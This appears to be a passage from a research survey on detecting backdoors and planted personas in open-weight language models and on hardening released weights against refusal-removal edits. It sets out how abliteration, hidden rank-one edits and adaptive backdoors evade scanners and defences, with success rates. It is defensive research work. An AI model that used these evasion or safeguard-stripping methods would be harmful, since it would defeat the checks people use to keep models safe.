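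An auditor who knows the trigger can test it directly. The matrices that read from the residual stream are a better place to look for an unknown trigger than the output matrices, because the model has to recognise a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked each word by how strongly its activation in the early layers aligned with the directions to which these matrices had become more sensitive. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, and the top words were "hate" and "whale", the hidden behaviours themselves. But the trigger also ranked high in the controls for the first three. The method finds words that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to, and the auditor still has to test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

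Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers triggers without running the suspect model. The hidden behaviour was a form of sycophancy. The model answered most questions about capital cities correctly, but when the trigger was present it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

The method runs the original model to find out what each token's vector looks like when it reaches a given layer. It then multiplies that vector by the change in the layer's reading matrices and measures the length of the result. A large result suggests that fine-tuning made the layer more sensitive to that token. On its own, this score is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a model tend to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its mean m and standard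 deviation d in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

z = (s − m) / d

A token that scores 5 in the suspect model gets z = 0 if clean models also average 5. A token that scores 3 ranks higher, with z = 4, if clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The method ranked part of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The training data also contained decoys, similar phrases followed by honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase. This partly addresses the problem with the controls in the other study.

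It is unknown whether the method would work on a modern chat model. Khilar tested no model larger than half a billion parameters, used one simple task, and put the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The method also doesn't show how to repair the model. Restoring every weight examined left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the changes in those weights are a sign of the trigger but aren't what makes the backdoor work.

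### An edit confined to a few heads

For persona circuits, the most important case is an edit to components like the three style modulation heads that Izawa and colleagues found. Nobody has tested these detectors on such an edit, but we can infer the probable result from how the detectors are defined.

In Qwen2.5-7B the three heads are in layer 20 of 28. Hurtado's audit covers roughly layers 9 to 18, and the method of Minder and colleagues reads the middle layer, around layer 14. A change in layer 20 cannot affect activations in earlier layers on the same text, so both methods would show no change. WeightWatch covers all but the last three layers, so it would include the edited matrix. A defender can fix the other two methods simply by running the same measurements on every layer.

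In Llama-3.1-8B the heads are in layer 14, which is one of the 12 layers that Hurtado's audit does cover. Those layers have 24 output matrices in total. Suppose a redistributor has hidden a rank-one edit to the heads inside an ordinary fine-tune, and the edited matrix has an energy of 1.0 while the other 23 have an energy of 0.1 each. The average is (1.0 + 23 × 0.1) / 24 = 0.14, barely above the 0.10 it would have been without the edit. Anyone who looked at the matrices one by one would see one value ten times as high as the rest. The average is better at detecting abliteration, which makes a similar change to many matrices, so a defender should check both the average and the individual values.

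Checking each matrix separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 24 matrices independently had a 1% chance of looking suspicious by accident, a clean model would have a 21% chance of at least one alarm. The defender can correct for this by recording the highest value in each of several clean fine-tunes and flagging a suspect only if its own highest value exceeds all of them. Khilar makes a similar correction when combining scores from several layers.

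An edit to three heads need not have rank one, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads supply 384 of the 3,584 columns in their layer's attention output matrix, so a change to those columns could have a rank of up to 384 and a low energy. It would still be conspicuous if the other columns had changed much less or not at all. A defender could split the matrix into its 28 heads and compare the size of the change in each. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a neural network to identify which weights fine-tuning has modified, and in small-scale tests it made half as many errors as earlier networks of its kind. A defender who has the original model can identify the modified weights exactly by subtracting the original weights from the current ones.

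Two experiments on backdoors offer some support for examining matrices separately. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make software agents issue hidden commands. It compares the distribution of values in each matrix with that of the same matrix in the original model, and gives a score of zero when the two are identical. The highest score for any matrix in Qwen3-4B was 0.0067 after backdoor fine-tuning and 0.0030 after benign fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, the highest scores were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The strongest signals were concentrated in early feed-forward matrices that read from the stream, which Hurtado's audit leaves out. The benign version of the larger model scored higher than the backdoored version of the smaller one, so no single threshold would work for both.

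The other experiment, Khilar's, shows that an attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that it fails to identify. In all eight such models, however, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, and lost that rank only when the method combined the scores. Reporting the top token from each place would have found the trigger, but would also have produced a longer list of candidates and an unknown number of false alarms.

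### Tests on personas

Some of these methods have been tested on models with something close to a harmful persona, but only where fine-tuning had produced it. Six of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues examined were emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. Using only the activation differences, the agent detected the bad training data or the odd behaviour in three of the six. The grading was lenient, since the agent could pass by naming the subject of the training data. An auditor who learned only that a model had been trained on medical text might well approve the model.

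Khilar's triggered sycophancy and the hostile view of Elon Musk also resemble personas, but each was limited to a narrow set of questions. None of these studies tested a broad harmful character written into chosen heads or directions.

Hurtado's audit could be adapted to look for a persona edit. The gap ratio measures refusal, so it could stay near 1 if the edit produced a villainous persona that still refused dangerous requests. A defender could replace the refusal direction with a persona vector or the Assistant Axis and check whether the suspect model's ordinary replies have moved along it. The energy could be used unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one LoRA, which made a model misaligned, would have an energy of exactly 1.0 in every matrix it changed, but so would a rank-one adapter that made the model more agreeable. The defender would still have to find out what the direction does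 to tell them apart.

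## Detecting an edit without the original, and proving where weights came from

A defender doesn't always have the original model to compare with. The uploader may have renamed the model or merged it with others, and the company using it may no longer know where it came from. The defender can then examine the suspect model by itself, or try to trace its origin through signatures and other records.

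### Measuring separation in the suspect alone

AMS, the scanner that Hurtado compared with his own audit, can look for missing safety training without the original. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, explains how it works. AMS gives the suspect 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It computes the difference in means from the suspect's own activations and scores every prompt along that direction. The separation is

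separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose harmful prompts score 6 on average and harmless ones score 1. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 5. If they have a standard deviation of 2.5, it is only 2. Among the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, AMS uses the one with the largest separation. A model passes if that separation is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2.

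| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, original chat version | 1.39 | 95% |

Abliteration cut the separation between prompts at layer 13, the original Llama's best layer, from 5.67 to 2.42. But AMS uses the layer that best separates the prompts in each suspect model, and in the abliterated Llama that layer had a separation of 3.33, which is close to passing.

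The abliterated Gemma passed. Its maker had used a different recipe because the usual weight edit works poorly with Gemma's rescaling step. The edit rotated the direction that separates the two groups of prompts but left the groups almost as far apart as before. AMS computes a new direction for each suspect model, so it can't detect the rotation. The uncensored Llama fine-tune kept both its separation and its direction. These results fit the earlier evidence that a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply, and AMS seems to measure recognition more than refusal.

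Messenger tested the thresholds on 14 models, recalculating them each time without the model under test, and classified 10 correctly. One of the four errors was arguably not an error, since the Mistral model that AMS marked as critical complied with nearly everything. The separations are imprecise, as 62% of their 95% confidence intervals included the pass mark of 3.5 when Messenger resampled the prompt pairs.

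He also suggests storing a clean model's directions in a file of about 50 kilobytes, so that defenders can compare a suspect with the original without downloading all the original's weights. The suspect fails if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the stored one, or if its separation has changed by more than 20%. The abliterated Llama clearly fails, with a similarity of 0.55 and a change of 41%. Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma as caught too, but at the layer where the original Gemma separated the prompts best, the figures were 0.83 and 15%, within both limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at other layers. Defenders also still have to get the file from someone they can trust.

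### Searching for an unknown trigger

Checking for missing refusals may not expose a backdoor, so a defender also needs to search for triggers. Tanveer built a scanner that can do this with or without the original. It inserts rare and special tokens into chat prompts, then checks the replies for requests to run programs, download files or take similar actions. The scanner never carries out these requests. It marks a model as backdoored if it finds such a request, suspicious if it finds weaker evidence, and clean if it finds nothing. The table shows its verdicts on 22 models.

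| | Marked backdoored | Marked suspicious | Marked clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A company that admitted only models marked clean would admit none of these. If it admitted every model not marked backdoored, it would admit 18, including one with a backdoor. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 uploads have backdoors and that the scanner performs as well on them as it did here. It would catch eight and leave the other two among 9,992 models marked suspicious. If the company admitted those 9,992, the chance that an admitted model has a backdoor would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

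These samples are too small to rely on. Catching four of five is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, and Tanveer refined the rule on the same models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 16% of clean models as backdoored would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 17 clean models. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,600 of the 10,000 uploads. But a reviewer can check each flag because the scanner reports the token and the request that followed it. One token made an altered Phi-4-mini output a request to open Notepad. The scanner can therefore provide good grounds for rejecting a model, but a clean scan is not yet a reason to accept one.

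The scanner is also poorly suited to finding personas, because it labels a model backdoored only if the model requests an action. When Tanveer scanned an edited GPT-2 whose hidden output was not an action, the scanner marked it only as suspicious. A model with a hidden villain persona that gives bad advice would probably get the same verdict as a clean model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. When the Microsoft team gave backdoored models only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message, the models often wrote out those examples, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for recurring strings. It then adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt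 to the added piece is weak, the replies differ from the usual ones, and the next token becomes easier to predict.

The scanner measures predictability by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Two tokens with a 50% chance each give an entropy of 1 bit. If a trigger shifts them to 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models trained to write insecure code. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

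Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the hidden output is fixed, and recommends using it alongside other defences. A persona produces varied replies, so it would probably be harder to find. The scanner would also need a new way to score those replies, because Bullwinkel and colleagues built scoring methods only for fixed phrases and insecure code.

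Editing weights directly may give the model nothing to memorise. Tanveer ran a similar leak test on two altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version trained on poisoned examples produced its hidden phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never its trigger. The version with directly edited weights produced neither. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model of each kind, but it suggests that this scanner may be less likely to catch an attacker who edits chosen components than one who fine-tunes.

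### Building a substitute for the original

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make their own reference model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a public model, which can come from a different family, until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and rank these by how much the activations differ.

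One of their test models had something close to a triggered persona, which became inappropriately romantic when a user disclosed acute emotional distress. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten from 0 to 1 by how relevant they were to this behaviour. The method scored 0.62, while a random order would score about 0.02. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups similar to the triggers, so an auditor with an arbitrary set of prompts might do worse. The method would also work poorly on a persona that is always present, because the substitute would learn it from the ordinary prompts.

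Other teams start from a model they already know is backdoored. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028, from a known hidden behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Could a profile of traits reveal a planted persona?

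A defender might notice an always-present persona by profiling the model's traits. Zeng and colleagues profiled the 53 traits whose persona vectors they extracted from Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They classified each trait by its average score out of 100 without steering and by how much the strongest steering raised that score.

| Class | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 |
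| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable vector |

Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one. In gpt-oss-20b, 29 were natural, 18 steerable and five intractable. These counts for gpt-oss-20b exclude evil, for which the usual method gave no vector. The natural traits were mostly ones a developer would want. Of 17 traits relevant to therapy, a psychologist judged ten undesirable, and none of those ten was natural in either model. If one of them were natural in a suspect model, that model would therefore deserve a closer look.

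Zeng and colleagues did not test their profile on a planted persona, so nobody yet knows whether it would reveal one. They also leave open whether the profile survives fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from a version of gpt-oss-20b with weaker safeguards, where the usual method did produce an evil vector. Weakening the safeguards had therefore changed what the profile measures, but nobody had planted a specific character in that model.

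The class labels would probably miss many harmful personas. Suppose a fifth of a model's replies score 90 for evil and the rest score 5. The average is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22, far below the 70 needed to count as natural, so evil could keep the same label it has in a clean model. An auditor should look at the individual scores as well as the average. But a persona that appears only when a trigger is present might not affect the unsteered scores at all.

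Without the original, an auditor also can't easily tell what a normal profile looks like. Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in a clean Qwen3-8B but only seven in a clean gpt-oss-20b. An auditor could profile other clean models from the suspect model's family, but even those may differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. Khilar had this problem when he used clean fine-tunes to set a threshold for his backdoor detector. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the threshold, and he had to rescale the weight changes to remove the false alarms.

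The full profile is also slow to compute. At 9.6 hours per trait on one graphics processor, profiling 53 traits in Qwen3-8B would take about three weeks. Zeng and colleagues found that the unsteered score alone predicted the class of 49 of the 53 traits. That score makes a quick screen, but computing it amounts to asking the model questions and grading the replies, which an auditor could do without persona vectors.

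### What hashes, signatures and lineage records prove

None of these methods can prove that a model is unaltered, so a defender also needs evidence of where the file came from. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If a download's hash matches the expected one, the download is almost certainly identical to the file that produced the expected hash. But the expected hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because an uploader can publish a malicious file together with its correct hash.

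A defender can't rely on a reference model named by the uploader, because the uploader may have edited that model too. Suppose someone abliterates a model and posts the result under two names, calling one the original. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives zero everywhere, and Hurtado's gap ratio is exactly 1. The defender has to get the reference, or its hash, from the developer through a channel the uploader doesn't control.

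A publisher can digitally sign a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. Tanveer lists signed repository commits and Sigstore, a system for signing software, among the available tools.

A signature lets a user detect whether someone other than the signer altered the file on its way to them. It is not evidence that the model behaves well. A malicious publisher, or an intruder who has stolen the key, can sign a backdoored model, and an honest publisher may have trained on poisoned data without knowing it.

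Lineage records trace a model to the ones it was built from. A record may be only the uploader's claim, but tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit also infer ancestry from the model's metadata, tokenizer and weight fingerprints. A defender can use this lineage to identify which original to obtain for comparison. Lineage can't rule out tampering, because a backdoored version of Llama is still descended from Llama.

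Many legitimate copies of a model fail an exact hash match. Quantization stores weights at lower precision, so a weight of 0.1237 becomes 0.12 if the stored values are 0.01 apart. A merge that averages two models turns weights of 0.2 and 0.4 into 0.3. Both change the hash, as a malicious edit would. Converting the file to another format can also change it.

A publisher can solve this by signing each quantized version separately. A defender could also quantize the signed original with the same software and settings and compare the results. Less exact checks tolerate rounding better. When Messenger quantized Llama-3.1-8B to four bits, the model's AMS separation fell only from 5.67 to 5.42. But a check that tolerates changes of that size could also miss a small malicious edit.

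There is little evidence that model hubs check weights for hidden behaviour. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its AI platform. This can catch code that runs when someone loads a model, but Microsoft treats backdoors in the weights as a separate threat. Tanveer warns that developers may download a model from a public hub and deploy it without anyone screening its weights. He has not run his scanner as a service for a hub.

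### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

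Their most general proof applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), as long as the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The backdoor responds to a digital signature that only the attacker can produce, so finding even one input on which the altered and original models disagree is as hard as forging a signature. The proof doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights, so for open-weight models it mainly shows the limits of behavioural testing.

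They also proved a stronger result, which holds even against defenders who can see both the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that the algorithm needs. Telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would then require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. This proof covers only models based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, not transformers.

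In this stronger result, the attacker also trains the model from the start. Someone who edits a released model is in a weaker position, because a defender with a trusted copy of the original can subtract its weights from the edited model's. The theorem shows only that the backdoored model looks like one honest training could have produced, not that it looks identical to a particular original.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it had run the agreed algorithm with properly generated random numbers. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than a signature, but producing it takes much more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps much less if the customer relies on the trainer's expertise to decide how to train the model.

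Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who teach a model which inputs count as triggers using only the labels on training examples. The training process has to learn the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together, while with a hard rule both stayed at chance.

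The argument assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model normally lacks. It also excludes triggers written directly into the weights, a method that an attacker with a map of the model's circuits might choose. Neither Kaneko's proof nor the stronger proof by Goldwasser and colleagues settles whether a defender without the original model could find such an edit in a transformer.

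## Making released weights harder to edit

Detection can't stop an owner who wants to strip the safeguards from her own copy of a model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the weights before release so that an edit fails or is less useful to the attacker. Such a defence helps only on a model's first release, because an attacker can use an unhardened version if one is already public.

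### Training refusal to survive the edit

Abliteration removes the refusal direction, so a developer can defend against it by removing that direction during training and teaching the model to refuse without it. ReFAT (Yu et al., 2025) does this and, according to Young, cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Young also describes extended-refusal training, which spreads refusal over many tokens of the reply. Abliteration lowered refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

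ReFAT did much worse against a stronger attack. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested a released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Removing the refusal direction in the standard way succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful prompts. An automated tool that searches for the most effective edit succeeded on 85.3%, close to its 88.7% success rate with no defence. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the original answered 94.8%.

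Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) trains a model to resist abliteration at the layer where an attacker could do the most harm. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) simulate abliteration at every layer during training and pick the layer where it makes harmful replies most likely. They then adjust the weights to make those replies less likely after abliteration. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it cut the rate from 93% to 49%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from zero to 11%.

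### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to leave nothing useful to find. They score each prompt along the difference-in-means direction at a given layer and measure how separable the two groups are:

d = (average harmful score − average harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores)

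Suppose harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones 1, with a variance of 1 in each group. Then d = 25 / 2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 3.5 and 3 and leaves the variances unchanged, d falls to 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. Shrinking the activations alone doesn't lower d, because halving every score would reduce the squared gap to 6.25 and the summed variances to 0.5, leaving d at 12.5.

At each training step, INSEP selects the prompts in a batch that are easiest to separate and adjusts a low-rank adapter to bring them together. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless questions. INSEP also trains the model to refuse after someone else has written a compliant opening for its reply, an attack known as prefilling.

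In Llama-3.2-1B, the chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, which is about chance level. A different direction still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time, so the model still distinguished them. Removing that direction from the defended model did not make it comply either, so its refusals seem to depend on something neither edit removes. As a side effect, an auditor who uses Hurtado's gap ratio could mistake the defended model for an abliterated one.

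Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks: four weight edits and prefilling. A classifier scored the harm in each reply from 0 to 1. A model that writes gibberish also gets a low harm score, so the researchers combined harm with measures of quality:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest quality score × share of MMLU score kept

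The lowest quality score is the smallest of three shares, which are the share of replies that are coherent, the share of replies that address the question, and the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest quality score was 0.936 and the model lost nothing on MMLU, which gives (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87.

The table shows averages over the models. The last column replaces average harm with the harm from whichever attack worked best on each model.

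| Defence | Average harm | Composite | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Some of the low harm scores come from broken models. LAT almost eliminated harm on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model refused 86% of harmless prompts. AMRA also almost eliminated harm on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, an ART model replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant.

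Models defended with ReFAT were more harmful on average than undefended models, which is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's earlier results. Brugere and colleagues applied ReFAT with its default settings to models other than Llama-3-8B, and those settings may not transfer. They also tried 100 other settings on Qwen2.5-7B, but the three versions ranked highest in their search still had lower composite scores than the undefended model.

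INSEP's lead is large, but its inventors chose the attacks, and the attack prompts came largely from the same public collections that INSEP trains on. In one check on Llama-3.2-1B, unfamiliar prompts didn't help the attacker, but letting the attacker also compute the direction at any of the last five token positions raised the worst-case harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. A version of INSEP trained on all five positions reduced that harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

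### Supplying a false direction

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal direction in place and try to make the attacker find a different one. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), alters a few feed-forward neurons that contribute little to the model. The altered neurons respond to the refusal direction, so they are most active on harmful prompts, and they output a large vector orthogonal to that direction.

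Suppose the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 4 at right angles to it. The attacker's difference in means is then (3, 4), whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction is 3 / 5 = 0.6. If the decoy is ten times as strong, the difference becomes (3, 40) and the similarity falls to 0.07, so the direction the attacker removes is almost entirely decoy.

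On Llama-3-8B, DDO cut the success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1% to 1.8% and the success rate of the automated search from 88.7% to 18%. DDO takes about two minutes to run on a single graphics processor. RepBend held the automated search to a 1.3% success rate, but it needs hours of training.

The protection weakens if the attacker, after removing one direction, computes a new difference in means on the edited model and removes that too. Over eight rounds, this attack reached a 65% success rate against a version of DDO with several kinds of decoy, and 58% against RepBend, which did best of the defences tested.

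Adding more decoys weakens each one, because a fixed total strength B spread evenly over k directions gives each a strength of B/√k. A total strength of 12 allows one decoy of strength 12 or four of strength 6. When Muhamed and colleagues went from one group of decoys to four, the success rate of an attack that removes one direction rose from 10% to 27%, while that of an attack that removes 16 fell from 5% to 2%. A developer therefore has to guess how many directions attackers will remove.

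### Attacks that a defence wasn't built for

An older group of defences is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning. One of them, TAR, simulates a few steps of this training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, arranges the weights so that learning harmful behaviour damages the model's general abilities. Both are designed for attackers who have to train the model, but the dangerous knowledge is usually already in the model, and abliteration uncovers it without training.

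Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration of Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded on 79% to 98% of harmful prompts when the model had defences against harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% when it had none. In another of their experiments on the same model, TAR held the success rate to 26%, but its training had lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4.

These success rates assume that an attacker will try many edited versions of a model. Kuo and colleagues created up to 96 versions of each model and counted a prompt as a success if any version complied. But far fewer versions can work almost as well. Against SEAM, the full set succeeded on 73% of the prompts in one benchmark, and ten versions chosen in advance using other prompts succeeded on 70%.

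A defence that blocks abliteration can still fail against fine-tuning, which is as serious as the reverse. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned defended copies of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The INSEP model's harm score rose to 0.717, close to the undefended model's 0.727, and none of the other defences did much better. In Kuo and colleagues' test, ART alone did not change fine-tuning's success rate. Combining ART with TAR lowered that rate from 76.6% to 43.0%, but abliteration still succeeded on 67% of prompts. Since fine-tuning a small model costs less than a dollar, a defence that blocks only abliteration gives the developer very little protection.

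Young also points out that INSEP and DDO may be less effective against edits that don't estimate a direction, such as ARA, because both defenses work by spoiling the attacker's estimate of one. In an INSEP model, harmful and harmless prompts still differ, though not along the usual direction, so ARA could still pull their outputs together. In a DDO model, ARA could reduce the decoy and the real refusal signal together.

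Neither the INSEP grid nor DDO's main comparison included ARA, so how well it would work against either defence is unknown. But ARA succeeded on the ordinary Gemma-4-31B where the plain direction-based edit failed, so a developer should test a defence against both kinds of edit.

### Letting refusal go and making the answers false

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. He trains the model under simulated abliteration so that, once edited, it answers chemical and biological requests fluently but gets a critical detail wrong. He separately trains the unedited model to preserve its refusals and ordinary answers. The behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by the edit.

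A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that training can make a behaviour appear almost only after abliteration. Russinovich taught the model to write a marker string in response to certain prompts. When he trained it under simulated abliteration, the marker appeared in 0.55% of replies before real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards.

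He then tested the defence on eight models, seven of which met his criteria. In those seven, between 51% and 90% of answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw that would make the procedure fail as written. The table shows three of the seven. The last column gives the share of 24 requests for which an attacker could reconstruct a fully correct procedure by taking the most common value for each detail across 64 answers.

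| Model | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, defended | Reconstructed from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

Whether voting works depends on how the errors are distributed. If 40% of answers give the right value for a detail and the other 60% are split among six wrong ones, the right value wins, but it loses if the 60% agree on one wrong value. On a larger set of requests to Qwen3-14B, an attacker who trusted only clear votes accepted 15 reconstructions, ten of which were false. On Qwen3.5-27B, every reconstruction accepted this way was correct, so the defence made single answers less reliable but didn't keep the information from a persistent attacker.

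False answers survived one kind of further training better than refusals did. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward the defended Qwen3-14B for complying, without checking whether its answers were true. More than half of its answers to new requests were still fatally flawed, compared with less than a tenth for an undefended model trained the same way. The defence does not protect against an attacker who can supply correct information. A procedure that fails could also still hurt someone who follows it.

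### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Developers can try to prevent that learning by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is the main example for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that its filter greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train them, though it also discarded many harmless documents. They conclude that filtering out an entire field of science can make a more durable safeguard, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows.

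Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and others in which filtering narrow scientific topics gave no lasting protection. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Hacking is especially awkward to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi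 K3, and the released model is still very capable at hacking. Attackers lost even less than that, because they can use another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

The result is weak evidence about filtering in general. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Whatever the base had learned about hacking was probably still there. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before the model trained on it, which is a much stronger intervention. Moonshot's scores also don't show how quickly fine-tuning could restore the lost skill.

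### Would any of this protect a persona?

These defences protect refusals or limit what an attacker gains by removing them. An attacker who wants to plant a harmful persona would normally fine-tune the model, and defences against abliteration do little to prevent that. Defences against fine-tuning are more relevant, but TAR, the best in Kuo and colleagues' comparison, still let half of the harmful prompts through. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from a harmful persona during training can also backfire.

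Filtering seems poorly suited to personas as well. Casper and colleagues find that it does not durably protect against simple tendencies such as toxicity, and a persona is closer to a tendency than to a body of technical knowledge. Models also learn malicious characters from ordinary writing about villains, so a developer would have to discard a lot of fiction and history to keep them out.

A developer could adapt INSEP by training malicious and ordinary replies to overlap along the persona vector. This would make it harder for an attacker to compute a useful vector, but also harder for the developer, who might want the same vector to check whether the model's character has changed.

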